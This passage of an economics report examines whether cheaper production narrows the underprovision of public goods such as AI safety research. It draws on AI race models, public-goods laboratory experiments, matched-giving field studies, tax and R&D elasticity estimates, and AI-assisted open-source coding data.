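None of these shares is a prediction of what developers would do voluntarily, because the regulator counts the danger to everyone, while the developer in the model has no goals of its own and follows orders. The model represents the developer's rivals only as a deadline. The ratio of 5% to 14.8% cannot serve as a provision ratio either, because the 5% is an assumption about where the developer starts and the 14.8% is the most that the limit on customers' losses allows, not the Samuelson optimum.

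### When safer systems encourage faster racing

A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), replaces the regulator with three competing laboratories, each of which chooses how much compute to use for capability research. A laboratory bears only a third of the danger its speed adds to the industry's total, and arriving earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. Gan sets the strength of this contest so that the laboratories choose the 50% baseline share, which again gives a 75% probability of catastrophe.

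If safety research then produces 25% more knowledge per month, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 63% at the old speed. But greater safety makes further speed less dangerous, so the laboratories raise their capability share to 61%, and the probability falls only to 66%. Across the improvements that Gan tests, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. The laboratories also speed up if a rule raises safety's share of compute from 5% to 25%. Capability research expands from 50% of compute to 75%, at the expense of customers, though the probability of catastrophe still drops to 54%.

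Better safety research thus still reduces risk, but by less than its direct effect. The model fixes laboratories' safety share, so it cannot show how much safety research they would choose to do. If they could choose, they would move all of their customers' compute into safety, because their payoff includes no revenue from serving customers during the period. That prediction would be implausible for companies that depend on this revenue.

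The two race models also differ on whether one firm's slowdown leads its rivals to slow down. UChicago Harris reports that if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower, safer approach, its competitors should slow down as well. In Gan's model, the rivals' response to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize. With three laboratories, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each laboratory would keep without winning it, and speed up if it is worth less. In the baseline, the prize is worth exactly three times that amount, so rivals do neither.

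Faster safety progress may not stop firms from racing once their capabilities are far beyond what is safe. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that risk a disaster once their capabilities exceed a safety threshold, which rises over time. When the firms are equally capable, they pause if they are only slightly above the threshold but race if they are far above it. They may still race even if safety advances almost as fast as they can develop new capabilities.

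### When customers want safety

Safety sometimes helps a developer win, although all of these races are modeled on the assumption that it helps little. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are both capable and safe. They represent this with a low or even negative θ. If θ is negative, better performance goes together with greater safety, and cheaper compute always makes identical developers safer.

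In Tsoy's model of a language model supplier and its competing clients, the market can produce this result. Accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, cost the client money through lost reputation or penalties. These costs grow with the client's sales, so safety training works like any other investment that lowers the cost of each sale.

Lower costs also let a client take business from its competitors. Suppose two clients sell close substitutes, with a substitutability of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each has costs of 0.5 per unit, and customers would pay up to 1 for the first unit. Under the model's profit formula, safety training that reduces one client's costs to 0.45 raises its profit by 36%, before the cost of the training, and lowers its competitor's by 13%. Their combined profit rises by only 12%. Because the client ignores its competitor's loss, it may pay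 for training that costs more than the two clients together gain from it. Competition therefore leads these clients to spend more on safety, whereas it leads developers in the races to spend less.

In the model, accidents do not harm the supplier's reputation, and the supplier may provide less shared training than would be best, though perhaps only moderately less. If accident costs are inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of safety data, and the supplier receives half of the total benefit, it buys 63% of the amount that would be best for it and its clients together. This calculation holds sales fixed and leaves out the clients' own training. With the same accident costs, ten beneficiaries who share the benefit equally and decide separately would together buy only 22% of the best amount. Cheaper safety data changes neither percentage because the price elasticity of demand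 for it is constant in this example.

Tsoy also finds that a legal minimum level of safety raises investment, although a strict minimum reduces profits and could slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market. The model assumes that more safety training never makes a system less useful. It also assumes that accidents are frequent and visible enough for firms to pay for them, which is not true of rare catastrophes.

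## Laboratory experiments on contributing when the return rises

All these models predict what people would buy, given an assumption about how much they value the public good. In laboratory experiments, experimenters set the payoffs themselves, so they can measure how close real people come to the optimum.

### The linear contribution game

Most of the experiments use a game that Isaac, Walker and Thomas introduced in 1984. Each member of a group receives some money and divides it between a private account and a group account. Players keep whatever they put in the private account. Money in the group account pays every member equally, no matter who contributed it. The marginal per capita return, *a*, is what each member earns when one player contributes one unit of money. With *n* players who each start with w, a player who gives gᵢ earns

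w − gᵢ + a(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

Suppose four players have 100 each and the return is 0.4, so each player receives 0.4 for every unit anyone contributes. If nobody contributes, each ends with 100. If everybody contributes everything, each ends with 160. But a player who keeps the 100 while the others contribute everything ends with 220, because a player gets back only 0.4 of each unit they contribute, whatever the others do.

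A selfish player contributes nothing if the return, a, is below 1 and everything if it is above 1. A group of n players earns n·a from each unit contributed, so it does best by contributing everything once a exceeds 1/n, which is 0.25 for four players.

A lower unit cost has the same effect as a higher return. If a unit of the public good is worth 1 to each player and costs p, one unit of money buys 1/p units of the good, so the return is 1/p. A unit cost of 2.5 gives a return of 0.4, and halving the cost to 1.25 doubles the return to 0.8. Because the optimum is to contribute everything, the share of money that players contribute equals the provision ratio. For selfish players, this ratio is 0% when the unit cost is above 1 and 100% when it is below 1.

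This design favours the hopeful view of cheaper production, because each extra unit of the public good is worth as much to players as the last, and money in one account is a perfect substitute for money in the other. In the earlier formula this means an infinite elasticity of substitution, so the gap closes as costs fall. The group optimum also takes up everyone's entire budget, which is implausible for safety research. The game can test whether people give more when giving gets cheaper, but not whether the worthwhile amount of research would grow as fast as giving.

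### What a higher return does

Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared groups of four and ten in which each member received either 0.3 or 0.75 from every unit contributed. Larger groups fell further short of the optimum if this return dropped as the group grew, as it might when a shared facility gets crowded. A group of ten with a return of 0.3 and a group of four with a return of 0.75 both earn a total of 3 from each unit contributed. Since the larger group did worse, its members must have cared about their own return as well as the total.

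Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, tested groups of up to 100 people. At a return of 0.3, groups of 40 and 100 came closer to the optimum than groups of 4 and 10, according to the summary in *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*. At 0.75, size had no significant effect. The standard theory, in which the provision ratio shrinks as contributors are added, gives no reason to expect larger groups to come closer to the optimum. But at a return of 0.3, each unit contributed produces a total benefit of 30 in a group of 100 and only 1.2 in a group of four, so people who care about the others have more reason to give in the larger group.

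A higher return makes giving cheaper for the giver and more useful to everybody else. *Private costs and public benefits* (Goeree, Holt and Laury, 2002) separated these two effects. Each of the 32 students in the experiment divided 25 tokens in ten situations, without learning what anyone else had done. A token was worth 5 cents if kept, and the table gives returns as a fraction of that value.

| Group size | Return to the giver | Return to each other member | Average share contributed |
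|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 42% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 43% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 42% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 57% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 47% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 58% |

A fall in unit cost raises both returns together. For a group of four, halving the cost corresponds to moving from the first row to the fourth, and the share contributed rises from 20% to 42%. Each token also buys twice as much, so the quantity of the public good rises more than fourfold, which implies a price elasticity of about 2.

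Nearly all of this increase comes from the giver's own return. Doubling the giver's return alone raised contributions from 20% to 43%, and then doubling the others' return as well made no difference. But contributions also rose from 20% to 42% when the giver's return stayed at 0.4 and the others' return tripled. Players also gave more when one person received 6 cents per token than when three people received 2 cents each.

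To explain the pattern, Goeree and colleagues fitted a model that combines altruism with random error. They estimate that the average player would give up at most 10 cents for another player to gain a dollar. Individual altruism estimates ranged from about −0.5, for a player who seemed to dislike others' gains, to almost 0.5. In a group of four with a common return of 0.4, only a player with an estimate above 0.5 would want to contribute, and nobody's was that high. At a return of 0.8 the threshold drops to 0.08, and 21 of the 32 players were above it. Without errors, contributions would have jumped from nothing to about two thirds of the maximum. Errors make the change more gradual. They also lose players less money as the return approaches 1, so some of the extra giving at high returns may be carelessness.

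Other experiments have had broadly similar results. Zelmer (2003), in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, pooled 27 studies with 711 groups and found that contributions increased significantly when the return was higher, when players could communicate, and when the same people stayed together. Contributions were lower when players had unequal endowments or had taken part in such experiments before. Organisations that fund safety research probably also have unequal resources and past experience of similar decisions.

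### An experiment with no response

*No response to changes in marginal incentives in one-shot public good experiments* (Struwe, Blanco and Walker, 2023) did not confirm the usual result that people contribute more when the return is higher, although the researchers had expected it to. Each participant made a single decision in a group of four, at a return of either 0.4 or 0.8, and never saw the other return. The 716 participants in the main experiments were either recruited through the online platform Prolific or students at Innsbruck, some of whom took part online and others in the laboratory.

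Participants gave 42% of their money on average at either return. In a third version, which combined the higher return with half the endowment to keep the maximum earnings the same, they gave 47%, which was not a statistically significant difference from the low-return version. The pooled samples were large enough to detect a difference of about 8 percentage points. Another 236 people decided how much to give before being asked what they expected others to give. Their contributions didn't differ significantly by return either, after a correction for multiple comparisons.

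The theory predicts this persistent shortfall when the price elasticity is 1, though the reason here seems to be different. Participants expected others to give between 39% and 49% whatever the return, and on average they gave about as much as they expected from others. If people are mainly trying to match each other, a lower price changes what they give only if they think it will change what others give.

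This result is hard to reconcile with earlier first-round data. Struwe and colleagues report that a higher return raised first-round contributions by about 15 percentage points in Isaac and Walker's groups of four, and by 20 to 30 points in three more recent experiments. Players in those experiments knew that more rounds would follow, so a generous first contribution could encourage others. Goeree's students made each decision only once, but they saw all ten situations on the same handout and could compare them.

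The organisations that pay for safety research watch the price fall and deal with one another for years, so their situation is closer to the experiments in which contributions responded to a higher return. Struwe and colleagues' result is a better guide to how a new donor who has never seen the old price would behave.

### Does giving last?

When people play the linear game repeatedly, contributions usually start at about half of the players' money and then decline. *Charitable Giving in the Laboratory*, by Menietti, Recalde and Vesterlund, shows data from 40 people who played 11 rounds in groups of four at a return of 0.5, with new groups each round. The share of players who gave nothing rose from 20% in the first round to 70% in the last. The median contribution reached zero by the ninth round, though the average stayed above zero throughout.

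Laury and Holt's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2008) notes that contributions persist in some experiments even after 60 rounds. This may be because nobody can give less than nothing, so random errors push the average above zero.

Andreoni found in 1988 that cooperation resumed when he restarted the game with the same players, so the decline isn't simply a matter of players learning that free riding earns them more. He later attributed the decline to frustrated attempts at kindness. Players who are willing to give if others do will stop when they see how little others give.

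Repetition thus lowers the provision ratio at a given return. However, Struwe and colleagues note that in previous experiments it also tended to widen the difference in giving between high and low returns. First-round results may therefore overstate how much people will keep giving and understate how much a lower cost matters.

### When giving something is in a player's own interest

Selfish players in the linear game give nothing or everything, unlike the contributors in the standard theory. Experimenters can bring the game closer to the theory by making the last units of private money less valuable than the first, so that a selfish player contributes part of the endowment.

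Keser (1996), in *Voluntary contributions to a public good*, studied groups of four who stayed together for 25 rounds. To earn as much as possible, a player should have contributed 35% of the endowment, whatever the others did. Players contributed about 50% on average and chose the 35% contribution only 27% of the time.

Willinger and Ziegelmeyer (2001), in *Strength of the Social Dilemma in a Public Goods Experiment*, set the amount a purely self-interested player would contribute at 35%, 50%, 65% or 80% of the endowment. Average contributions rose with this amount, but players gave significantly more than it only when it was 35%. If this holds more generally, people give less beyond what self-interest alone would justify as production gets cheaper, so total contributions rise by less than the theory predicts.

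In some games, contributions did not rise with the return. Menietti and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment by Isaac and Walker in which players contributed about half of their endowment on average, whether a selfish player would have contributed 20% or 50%. A model with selfish players would predict that the provision ratio more than doubled between the two versions.

Menietti and colleagues suspect that many players in these experiments were confused. The payoffs usually followed a curve, so a player who chose close to the best amount lost very little. Someone who didn't understand the payoffs might choose a number near the middle. Players chose the selfish amount much more often in games with simpler payoffs, where the cost of giving rises in a few clear steps. With repeated play, the average contribution moved towards the selfish amount, wherever it was. The selfish theory therefore seems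 to describe experienced contributors better than the usual 50% would suggest.

In Keser's game and in Willinger and Ziegelmeyer's, the group still does best if everybody gives everything. In the stepped games, the optimum can also be below the full endowment, so it can rise when costs fall. Suppose two players each receive 1 from every unit of a public good. Each player's first 4 units cost 0.8 each, the next 4 cost 1.6 each, and any more cost 3.2 each. A selfish player provides 4 units, since the fifth would cost 1.6 and bring that player only 1. The pair would do best if each provided 8, since a ninth unit from either player would cost 3.2 and bring the pair only 2. The provision ratio is therefore 4/8, or 50%.

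If all the costs halve, each selfish player provides 8 units. Further units now cost 1.6 and are worth 2 to the pair, so the optimum also rises. If each player could provide 8 more of them, the optimum is 16 each and selfish players still provide 50% of it. If each could provide only 2 more, the optimum is 10 each and they provide 80%. An experimenter could run both versions to test whether real players follow this pattern. But the experimenter would choose how many worthwhile units remain, and for safety research that number is the main unknown.

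### Laboratory tests of crowding out

In 1993, Andreoni tested the standard theory's prediction of complete crowding out. According to Menietti and colleagues, players in groups of three played for 20 rounds, changing partners every four rounds, and looked up their earnings in a payoff table. In one version, part of each player's contribution was a compulsory tax.

Crowding out was large but incomplete. Players cut their voluntary gifts by about 71% of the tax, so total supply rose by about 29% of it. This fits the warm-glow theory, but confusion could produce a similar result. For example, a confused player who always gives half of what is left after the tax would cut their gift by half of the tax. Players in Andreoni's experiment chose the selfish amount only 34% of the time without the tax and 24% with it.

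In 1998, Gary Bolton and Elena Katok used a simpler game with two players, one of whom could give money to the other. Some givers started with $18 and their partners with $2, while others started with $15 and their partners with $5. A giver who cared only about how much each person ended up with would give $3 less in the second case. Giving actually fell by about three quarters of that amount. Because givers didn't have to predict anyone else's behaviour, this result is better evidence that people value the act of giving.

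The two estimates are close, but Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues' criticism of single measurements applies to both.

If these results applied to AI developers, a developer that published more safety research would displace less of its rivals' work than the standard theory predicts. But a company has less reason than a student to contribute for the sake of giving, apart from any gain in reputation.

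### Small stakes and fixed groups

The amounts of money in these experiments are small. In Goeree and colleagues' experiment, a full set of tokens was worth $1.25, and giving them all away cost a player 75 cents at the lower return and 25 cents at the higher one. Many people will spend 25 cents to be kind or to avoid feeling selfish. Goeree and colleagues doubt that someone who would give up 10 cents for another person to gain a dollar would also give up $100 for a stranger to gain $1,000. A developer that pays $12 million for a team-year of safety testing has to justify the expense to investors, and its rivals may spend the same money on a better product.

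The experimenter also decides who is in the group. Outside the laboratory, a fall in cost can bring in universities, charities or small companies that couldn't previously afford to contribute. It can also lead an existing funder to expect that others will now take care of the problem. An experiment with a fixed group of four can show how its members respond to each other, but not who would join or leave.

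The price changes in these experiments are modest. Most compare returns between 0.3 and 0.8, which is like cutting the unit cost by half or somewhat more. A tenfold cut would raise a return of 0.4 to 4, and players would then make money by contributing even if nobody else did. In the linear game, each unit of the public good is worth as much as the one before, so such a cut would end the shortfall.

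## Field experiments and tax records on the price of giving

Fundraisers and governments can change the price of giving for people who are spending their own money. If a donor promises to match other gifts one for one, someone who gives $1 delivers $2 to the charity, so delivering $1 costs 50 cents. More generally, if the matching donor adds m dollars to each dollar given, the price is 1/(1 + m). A tax deduction lowers the price by refunding part of the gift. A person who pays 40% tax on their last dollar of income and deducts a $1 gift pays 60 cents for it. With a refund rate of r, the price is 1 − r, so a one-for-one match and a 50% refund set the same price.

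Nobody knows the Samuelson optimum for a real charity, but researchers can observe donors' outlay, which is what they pay after any refund, not counting any match. If the price of giving halves and outlay stays the same, the charity receives twice as much, so the price elasticity is 1. When the price falls, outlay rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

### A match offered to 50,000 donors

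In August 2005, an American civil liberties charity wrote to 50,083 past donors. For *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, Karlan and List (2007) randomly varied the letters. A third of the donors received the usual appeal. The others learned that a fellow member would add $1, $2 or $3 to every dollar they gave, up to a limit.

| Match per dollar given | Price of delivering $1 | Share who gave | Donors' outlay per letter | Received by the charity per letter |
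|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 | 1.8% | $0.81 | $0.81 |
| $1 | $0.50 | 2.1% | $0.94 | $1.87 |
| $2 | $0.33 | 2.3% | $1.03 | $3.08 |
| $3 | $0.25 | 2.3% | $0.94 | $3.75 |

Offering a match raised donors' own spending by 19% on average. The increase came from more people giving, since the average gift was slightly smaller with a match. More generous matches had no clear further effect. Donors spent 94 cents per letter whether the price of giving was 50 cents or 25 cents.

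Karlan and List report an elasticity of 0.30, which compares the change in donors' outlay with the change in price. Measured by what the charity received, the elasticity is about 1.2 between prices of $1 and 50 cents, and 1.0 between 50 and 25 cents. Given the standard errors, the data are consistent with anything from about 0.65 to 1.35 for the second figure.

In the simplest theoretical model, cheaper production narrows the proportional shortfall if demand becomes less elastic as the price falls. The drop in elasticity from 1.2 to 1.0 fits that condition, but the first figure may not measure a response to price at all. The match raised outlay by 55% in states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004 and had little effect in the others, though donors everywhere faced the same prices. Karlan and List suggest that donors' political surroundings affect how they respond. People can also infer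 from a match that somebody trusts the charity with a large sum, which could persuade them to give even if they ignore the price.

### A lead gift without a match

Separating the two effects requires telling some donors about a large gift that doesn't depend on what they do. Huck and Rasul (2010) did this in *Matched Fundraising* with the Bavarian State Opera, which was raising money for a music project for disadvantaged children. They sent each of four letters to about 3,700 operagoers. One letter didn't mention a major donor. Another announced that a donor had given €60,000. The other two said the donor's money would be used to match gifts, at 50% in one letter and 100% in the other, up to a total of €60,000.

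| Letter | Price of delivering €1 | Share who gave | Average gift | Received per donor, with match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No major donor | €1.00 | 3.7% | €74 | €74 |
| Lead gift, no match | €1.00 | 3.5% | €132 | €132 |
| 50% match | €0.67 | 4.2% | €101 | €151 |
| 100% match | €0.50 | 4.2% | €92 | €185 |

Announcing the lead gift raised the average gift by 78% without changing the price of giving. Adding a match reduced the average gift from that level. Counting letters that brought no gift, donors themselves gave about €4.60 per letter with the lead gift alone, €4.20 with the 50% match and €3.80 with the full match. The differences in the share of recipients who gave were not statistically significant.

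The apparent elasticity depends on which letters we compare. If we compare the full match with the letter that didn't mention a donor, the elasticity of the amount received per donor is 1.3. If we compare it with the lead gift letter, the elasticity is only 0.5, or about 0.7 if we include the larger share of people who gave. Karlan and List could make only the first comparison. Huck and Rasul got a similar answer when they repeated that method on the opera data, so some of the response to the American match was probably due to the news of a major donor.

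Huck and Rasul consider another explanation for the higher giving, that people who heard about the unconditional gift thought the project had more money. But this belief should have made them give less, if extra money does less good for a well-funded project. Huck and Rasul instead interpret the announcement as a sign of the project's quality. The standard theory predicts the opposite response, that people reduce their own gifts after an outside donation.

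These operagoers were probably well off, and poorer donors may respond differently. *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match*, a summary on Huck's website, describes an experiment with 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan in which matching raised total giving by 37%. It attributes the difference to poorer donors' greater sensitivity to price.

### Matches and refunds

In the lab and in the field, a one-for-one match and a 50% refund usually have different effects, though they would have the same effect if donors cared only about their own consumption and what the charity received. *Impure Impact Giving* (Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2021) compares the two using data on donations to a university in Indiana.

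In 2009, a member of the class of 1960 offered $3 million to match gifts that classmates made over 19 months. The researchers compared the class's giving before, during and after the match with that of other classes, allowing for the usual rise in gifts around a fiftieth anniversary. The elasticity, measured by what the university received, was about 1.2.

Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm studied the effect of a refund using a state tax credit that returned half of a couple's donation, up to a donation of $400. Above $400, each extra dollar donated cost the couple a full dollar. If donors were sensitive to the price, many who would otherwise have given somewhat more should have stopped at exactly $400. After allowing for donors' general tendency to give round amounts, they found only a little of this bunching, which implied a price elasticity of about 0.2.

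The two estimates imply similar cheques even though they look very different, so donors seem to decide mainly on the size of the cheque. With an elasticity of 1.2, a donor who would have given $100 writes a cheque for about $110 when somebody matches it, and the university receives $220. With an elasticity of 0.2, a 50% refund raises the cheque to about $115, which is all the university receives, and the donor's final cost is about $57.

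Warm glow could explain this. A match makes it cheaper to get money to the university, but the donor still has to give up a dollar to have the satisfaction of giving a dollar. A refund makes both cheaper. Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm's model shows why a match alone reveals little about motives. Someone who cares only about the size of their own gift will write the same cheque with or without a match. The charity then receives twice as much, so the donor appears to have an elasticity of 1 despite ignoring the price. This could explain the flat outlay in Karlan and List's experiment. However, the Indiana estimates reject both the hypothesis that donors care only about warm glow and the hypothesis that they care only about results.

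The way fundraisers ask also matters. In *Subsidizing Unit Donations*, Diederich, Eckel and colleagues (2020) gave 558 people $2 for completing an online survey and let them use it to buy food packages, normally 50 cents each, for malnourished children in South Sudan. They offered some people a match, some a refund and others a discount to 33 or 25 cents. The three subsidies were equally effective, both in what people spent and in what the charity received. The usual advantage of matching disappeared when people chose a number of packages instead of a sum of money.

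Clochard, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving*, pooled 137 estimates from 26 experimental papers. The average price elasticity of the money charities received was 1.75. It was 2.44 for matches and 0.73 for refunds, and this gap was smaller in the field than in the laboratory. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results lowered the overall average to 1.12.

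Where a paper reported no elasticity, Clochard and colleagues divided the percentage change in donations by the percentage cut in price. By this method, a donor whose outlay stays level when the price halves has an elasticity of 2, because the charity receives 100% more after a 50% cut. An elasticity of 1.75 therefore doesn't mean that outlay rises substantially when giving gets cheaper. Their separate estimate for outlay is easier to interpret. Its elasticity was 0.09 before the correction, close to no change, and after the correction outlay fell slightly as giving became cheaper.

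Results vary across studies by far more than sampling error can explain. A new experiment could plausibly find an elasticity of 4, or find that a lower price slightly reduces what charities receive. Donors' outlay stays roughly level in the average experiment, but this variation makes the average a poor forecast for any one charity.

### Evidence from tax returns

Tax records cover more people over longer periods than fundraising experiments do, and they include large gifts. But governments don't set tax rates at random. In a progressive tax system, people with high incomes get larger refunds, so a researcher who compares rich and poor donors in one year can mistake the effect of income for that of price. Following the same people through a tax reform helps, though their incomes may change at the same time. They may also bring gifts forward or delay them to get the larger refund.

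| Evidence | Price elasticity of donations |
|---|---|
| Comparisons between American households | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| American tax returns across two reforms, lasting changes in price | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| The same returns, temporary changes in price | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| French tax changes | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| British tax returns, 2005–2013 | about 0.3 |

Huck and Rasul list most of these estimates and cite a review of 69 studies, nearly all American, with an average estimate of 1.1. The separate figures for lasting and temporary changes come from work by Gerald Auten, Holger Sieg and Charles Clotfelter that Karlan and List cite. Almunia, Guceri and colleagues estimated the British figure in *More Giving or More Givers?* (2019), using every self-assessment tax return over nine years and a large tax reform in 2010. Two thirds of the response came from existing donors giving more, and one third from people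 starting or stopping donations.

At an elasticity of 1.1, halving the price of giving would raise the amount donors spend by 7%. At 0.3, donations would rise by 23%, but the amount donors spend would fall by 38%. The older American studies therefore suggest that donors spend about as much when giving gets cheaper, while the British study suggests that they keep much of the saving.

A technology that makes research cheaper is unlikely to disappear the following year, so the response to lasting changes matters more here, which favours the estimates near 1. However, economists disagree about whether people respond more to lasting or temporary changes. An earlier study by William Randolph found a short-run elasticity of 1.55, higher than the usual long-run figures, as one would expect if people time their gifts to save tax. His result and that of Auten and colleagues depend on how each study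 separates temporary changes in income or price from permanent ones.

### When the government pays too

Lower costs may also attract new funders, so it matters how existing donors respond to those funders. In the laboratory experiments, players cut their voluntary gifts by roughly three quarters of the amount of a compulsory contribution. For real charities, researchers can compare donations before and after a government grant.

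In *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne (2011) used a panel of more than 8,000 American charities to estimate how grants affect private donations. A grant reduced donations by about 75% of its value. This is close to the laboratory figure, but mainly for a different reason, which is that charities spent less on fundraising after receiving grants. Donors who no longer receive an appeal give less even if they know nothing about the grant.

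De Wit and Bekkers (2017), in *Government Support and Charitable Donations*, pooled the wider literature and found that the estimated effect of government support on private donations depends heavily on the method. In experiments, an extra dollar of government support reduced private donations by 64 cents on average. In other studies, it was associated with an increase of 6 cents. About two thirds of the estimates were negative and one third positive.

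In experiments, donors know exactly how much the government has contributed and have little else to respond to. Outside the laboratory, donors often don't know about a grant, and those who do may take it as a sign of quality, like the lead gift to the opera. Grants and donations may also rise together because a famine increases both or because a well-run charity attracts more of both, so a simple comparison can hide crowding out. Andreoni and Payne used statistical methods designed to remove this problem, so their 75% is a more credible estimate of what a grant causes than the pooled average of the non-experimental studies. But it describes American charities that can cut back on fundraising, which a company that pays for its own research cannot do.

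### Research spending by firms

Tax relief for research and development (R&D) provides closer evidence on companies, because their R&D, like much safety research, is often an impure public good.

Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2023), in *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?*, studied a 2008 British reform that raised the size limit below which firms qualified for more generous R&D tax relief. They compared firms just below the new limit with otherwise similar firms just above it. Those that qualified did considerably more R&D, with an elasticity of about 4. They also obtained more patents, so they weren't simply relabelling ordinary spending as research to claim the relief. Firms working on related technologies innovated more too.

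The researchers think this unusually large response reflects smaller firms' difficulty in financing research, since tax relief gives them cash as well as a lower price. Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams (2019), in *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation*, conclude from the wider literature that a 10% cut in the tax-adjusted price of R&D eventually raises the amount of R&D by at least 10%. So companies' spending on research seems to hold level or rise when research gets cheaper, unlike the donations in the British tax records. The response of a large AI company that can easily raise money is probably closer to this lower estimate than to 4.

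A higher R&D budget doesn't necessarily buy proportionally more research. If the supply of scientists is limited, some of the money goes into higher salaries. Patent counts can partly show whether research increased, but many useful results are never patented.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, measured how much of the benefit of research goes to other firms. One company's R&D can help others that work on similar technologies, and it can also take customers from competitors. They separated these effects by measuring how close firms were in technology and in the markets they served. Across American firms, the return to society was about 55% and the return to the firm itself about 21%. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, updated the work, put the ratio of society's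 return to the firm's at about four to one, and found spillovers as large in the 2010s as in the mid-1980s.

This ratio compares the value of one more unit of research to society and to the firm. It doesn't show how many more units would be worth having. If a firm receives a quarter of the benefit of its research at every quantity, and demand has a constant elasticity, the provision ratio in the earlier model is one quarter raised to the power of the elasticity. That is 25% for an elasticity of 1, but only 0.4% for an elasticity of 4. The lower figure would mean that society needs about 250 times as much R&D, which is hard to believe. The British estimate comes from small firms and a modest change in price, and demand would surely become less elastic long before research grew that much.

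These studies also leave out some of the benefits that matter most for safety research. They infer spillovers from other firms' productivity, patents and market value, so they don't count the disasters that research prevents or the harm those disasters would have done to people outside the industry. A developer's share of the benefit of research into catastrophic risks may be well below a quarter.

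### From a subsidy to cheaper production

The next table applies some of these elasticities to a tenfold fall in production costs, assuming contributors respond to it as they did to a subsidy.

| Evidence | Elasticity | Quantity supplied | Outlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| British tax returns | 0.3 | × 2 | × 0.2 |
| American match, between 50 and 25 cents | 1.0 | × 10 | × 1 |
| Indiana match | 1.2 | × 16 | × 1.6 |
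| Tax relief for smaller British firms | 4 | × 10,000 | × 1,000 |

The last row is impossible for any real company, and it illustrates that an elasticity estimated from a small price change is of little use for predicting the effect of a large one. Even the most generous match in Karlan and List's experiment cut the price of giving only to a quarter of its original level.

The results in the first three rows are more believable, and supply grows in each. But they don't show whether supply gets closer to the optimum, which rises when production gets cheaper but not when a subsidy is introduced.

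If donors decide how much to spend and ignore the price, a tenfold fall in cost would raise supply tenfold. The change in the provision ratio would then depend on how fast the optimum grows. If the optimum grew by a factor of 3.2, as it would with an elasticity of 0.5, the ratio would roughly triple, as long as supply had started well below the optimum. If the optimum grew a hundredfold, the ratio would fall by 90%. The field experiments are consistent with donors behaving this way, so the same data on giving are compatible with either outcome.

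Donors may also respond to a subsidy because it is temporary. A match usually expires after a few weeks, so some of the extra money may come from gifts that people would have made later or to another charity. Karlan and List cite Stephan Meier's experiment with students in Zurich, in which those who had been offered a match later gave less than those who hadn't. A fall in production costs has no deadline and doesn't come with another donor's endorsement of the cause.

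Many donors won't notice that production has become cheaper, because most charities ask for money without saying what a unit of their work costs. A matching offer, by contrast, states the price clearly. Diederich and colleagues report that Joshua Lewis and Deborah Small found lower donations when people learned that a unit of help was cheap. The effect disappeared or reversed when the same price was expressed as the number of units a dollar would buy. A company that pays for its own research knows what it costs, so its response to cheaper production is probably closer to its response to a tax credit.

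## Open-source software and clean energy after costs fell

AI tools have cut the time it takes to write open-source software, so the cost of production itself has fallen, not just the price of giving. Anyone may use, copy and change the code, which makes open-source software the closest observed case of a public good whose production AI has begun to automate. Solar and wind power became cheaper over a longer period, for other reasons.

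### Why people write software for everyone

Programmers often write a tool because they need it themselves, and they may lose nothing by letting others use it. In *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) note that a popular project can also bring its author a reputation, job offers, consulting work or buyers for paid extras such as a hosted version. Companies also pay employees to work on open-source projects. Koren and colleagues cite a 2024 survey that estimated organisations' contributions at $7.7 billion a year, mostly in employees' time.

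Open-source software is an impure public good, and its private rewards are small compared with its value. Koren and colleagues estimate that developing it costs about 0.1% of what it is worth to users. This figure compares total cost with total value, but the optimal amount of software depends on the value of one more program. The estimate therefore doesn't imply that a thousand times as much software would be best.

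### More code than finished software

Early AI tools had modest effects. GitHub, the largest site for open-source projects, offers an assistant called Copilot, which at first only suggested code as a programmer typed. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (2024) found that Copilot raised accepted code contributions by about 6% across 7,637 projects. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI writes 29% of new functions in the programming language Python in the United States, but that it has raised programmers' code contributions by only 3.6%.

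Newer tools do much more. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted autocomplete, interactive agents that edit code while the developer watches, or autonomous agents that carry out whole tasks. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active one year earlier, because people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. The table shows the separate effects of autocomplete and interactive agents 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a recorded set of changes, a pull request asks a project to accept changes, and a release is a numbered version for users.

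| Outcome | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

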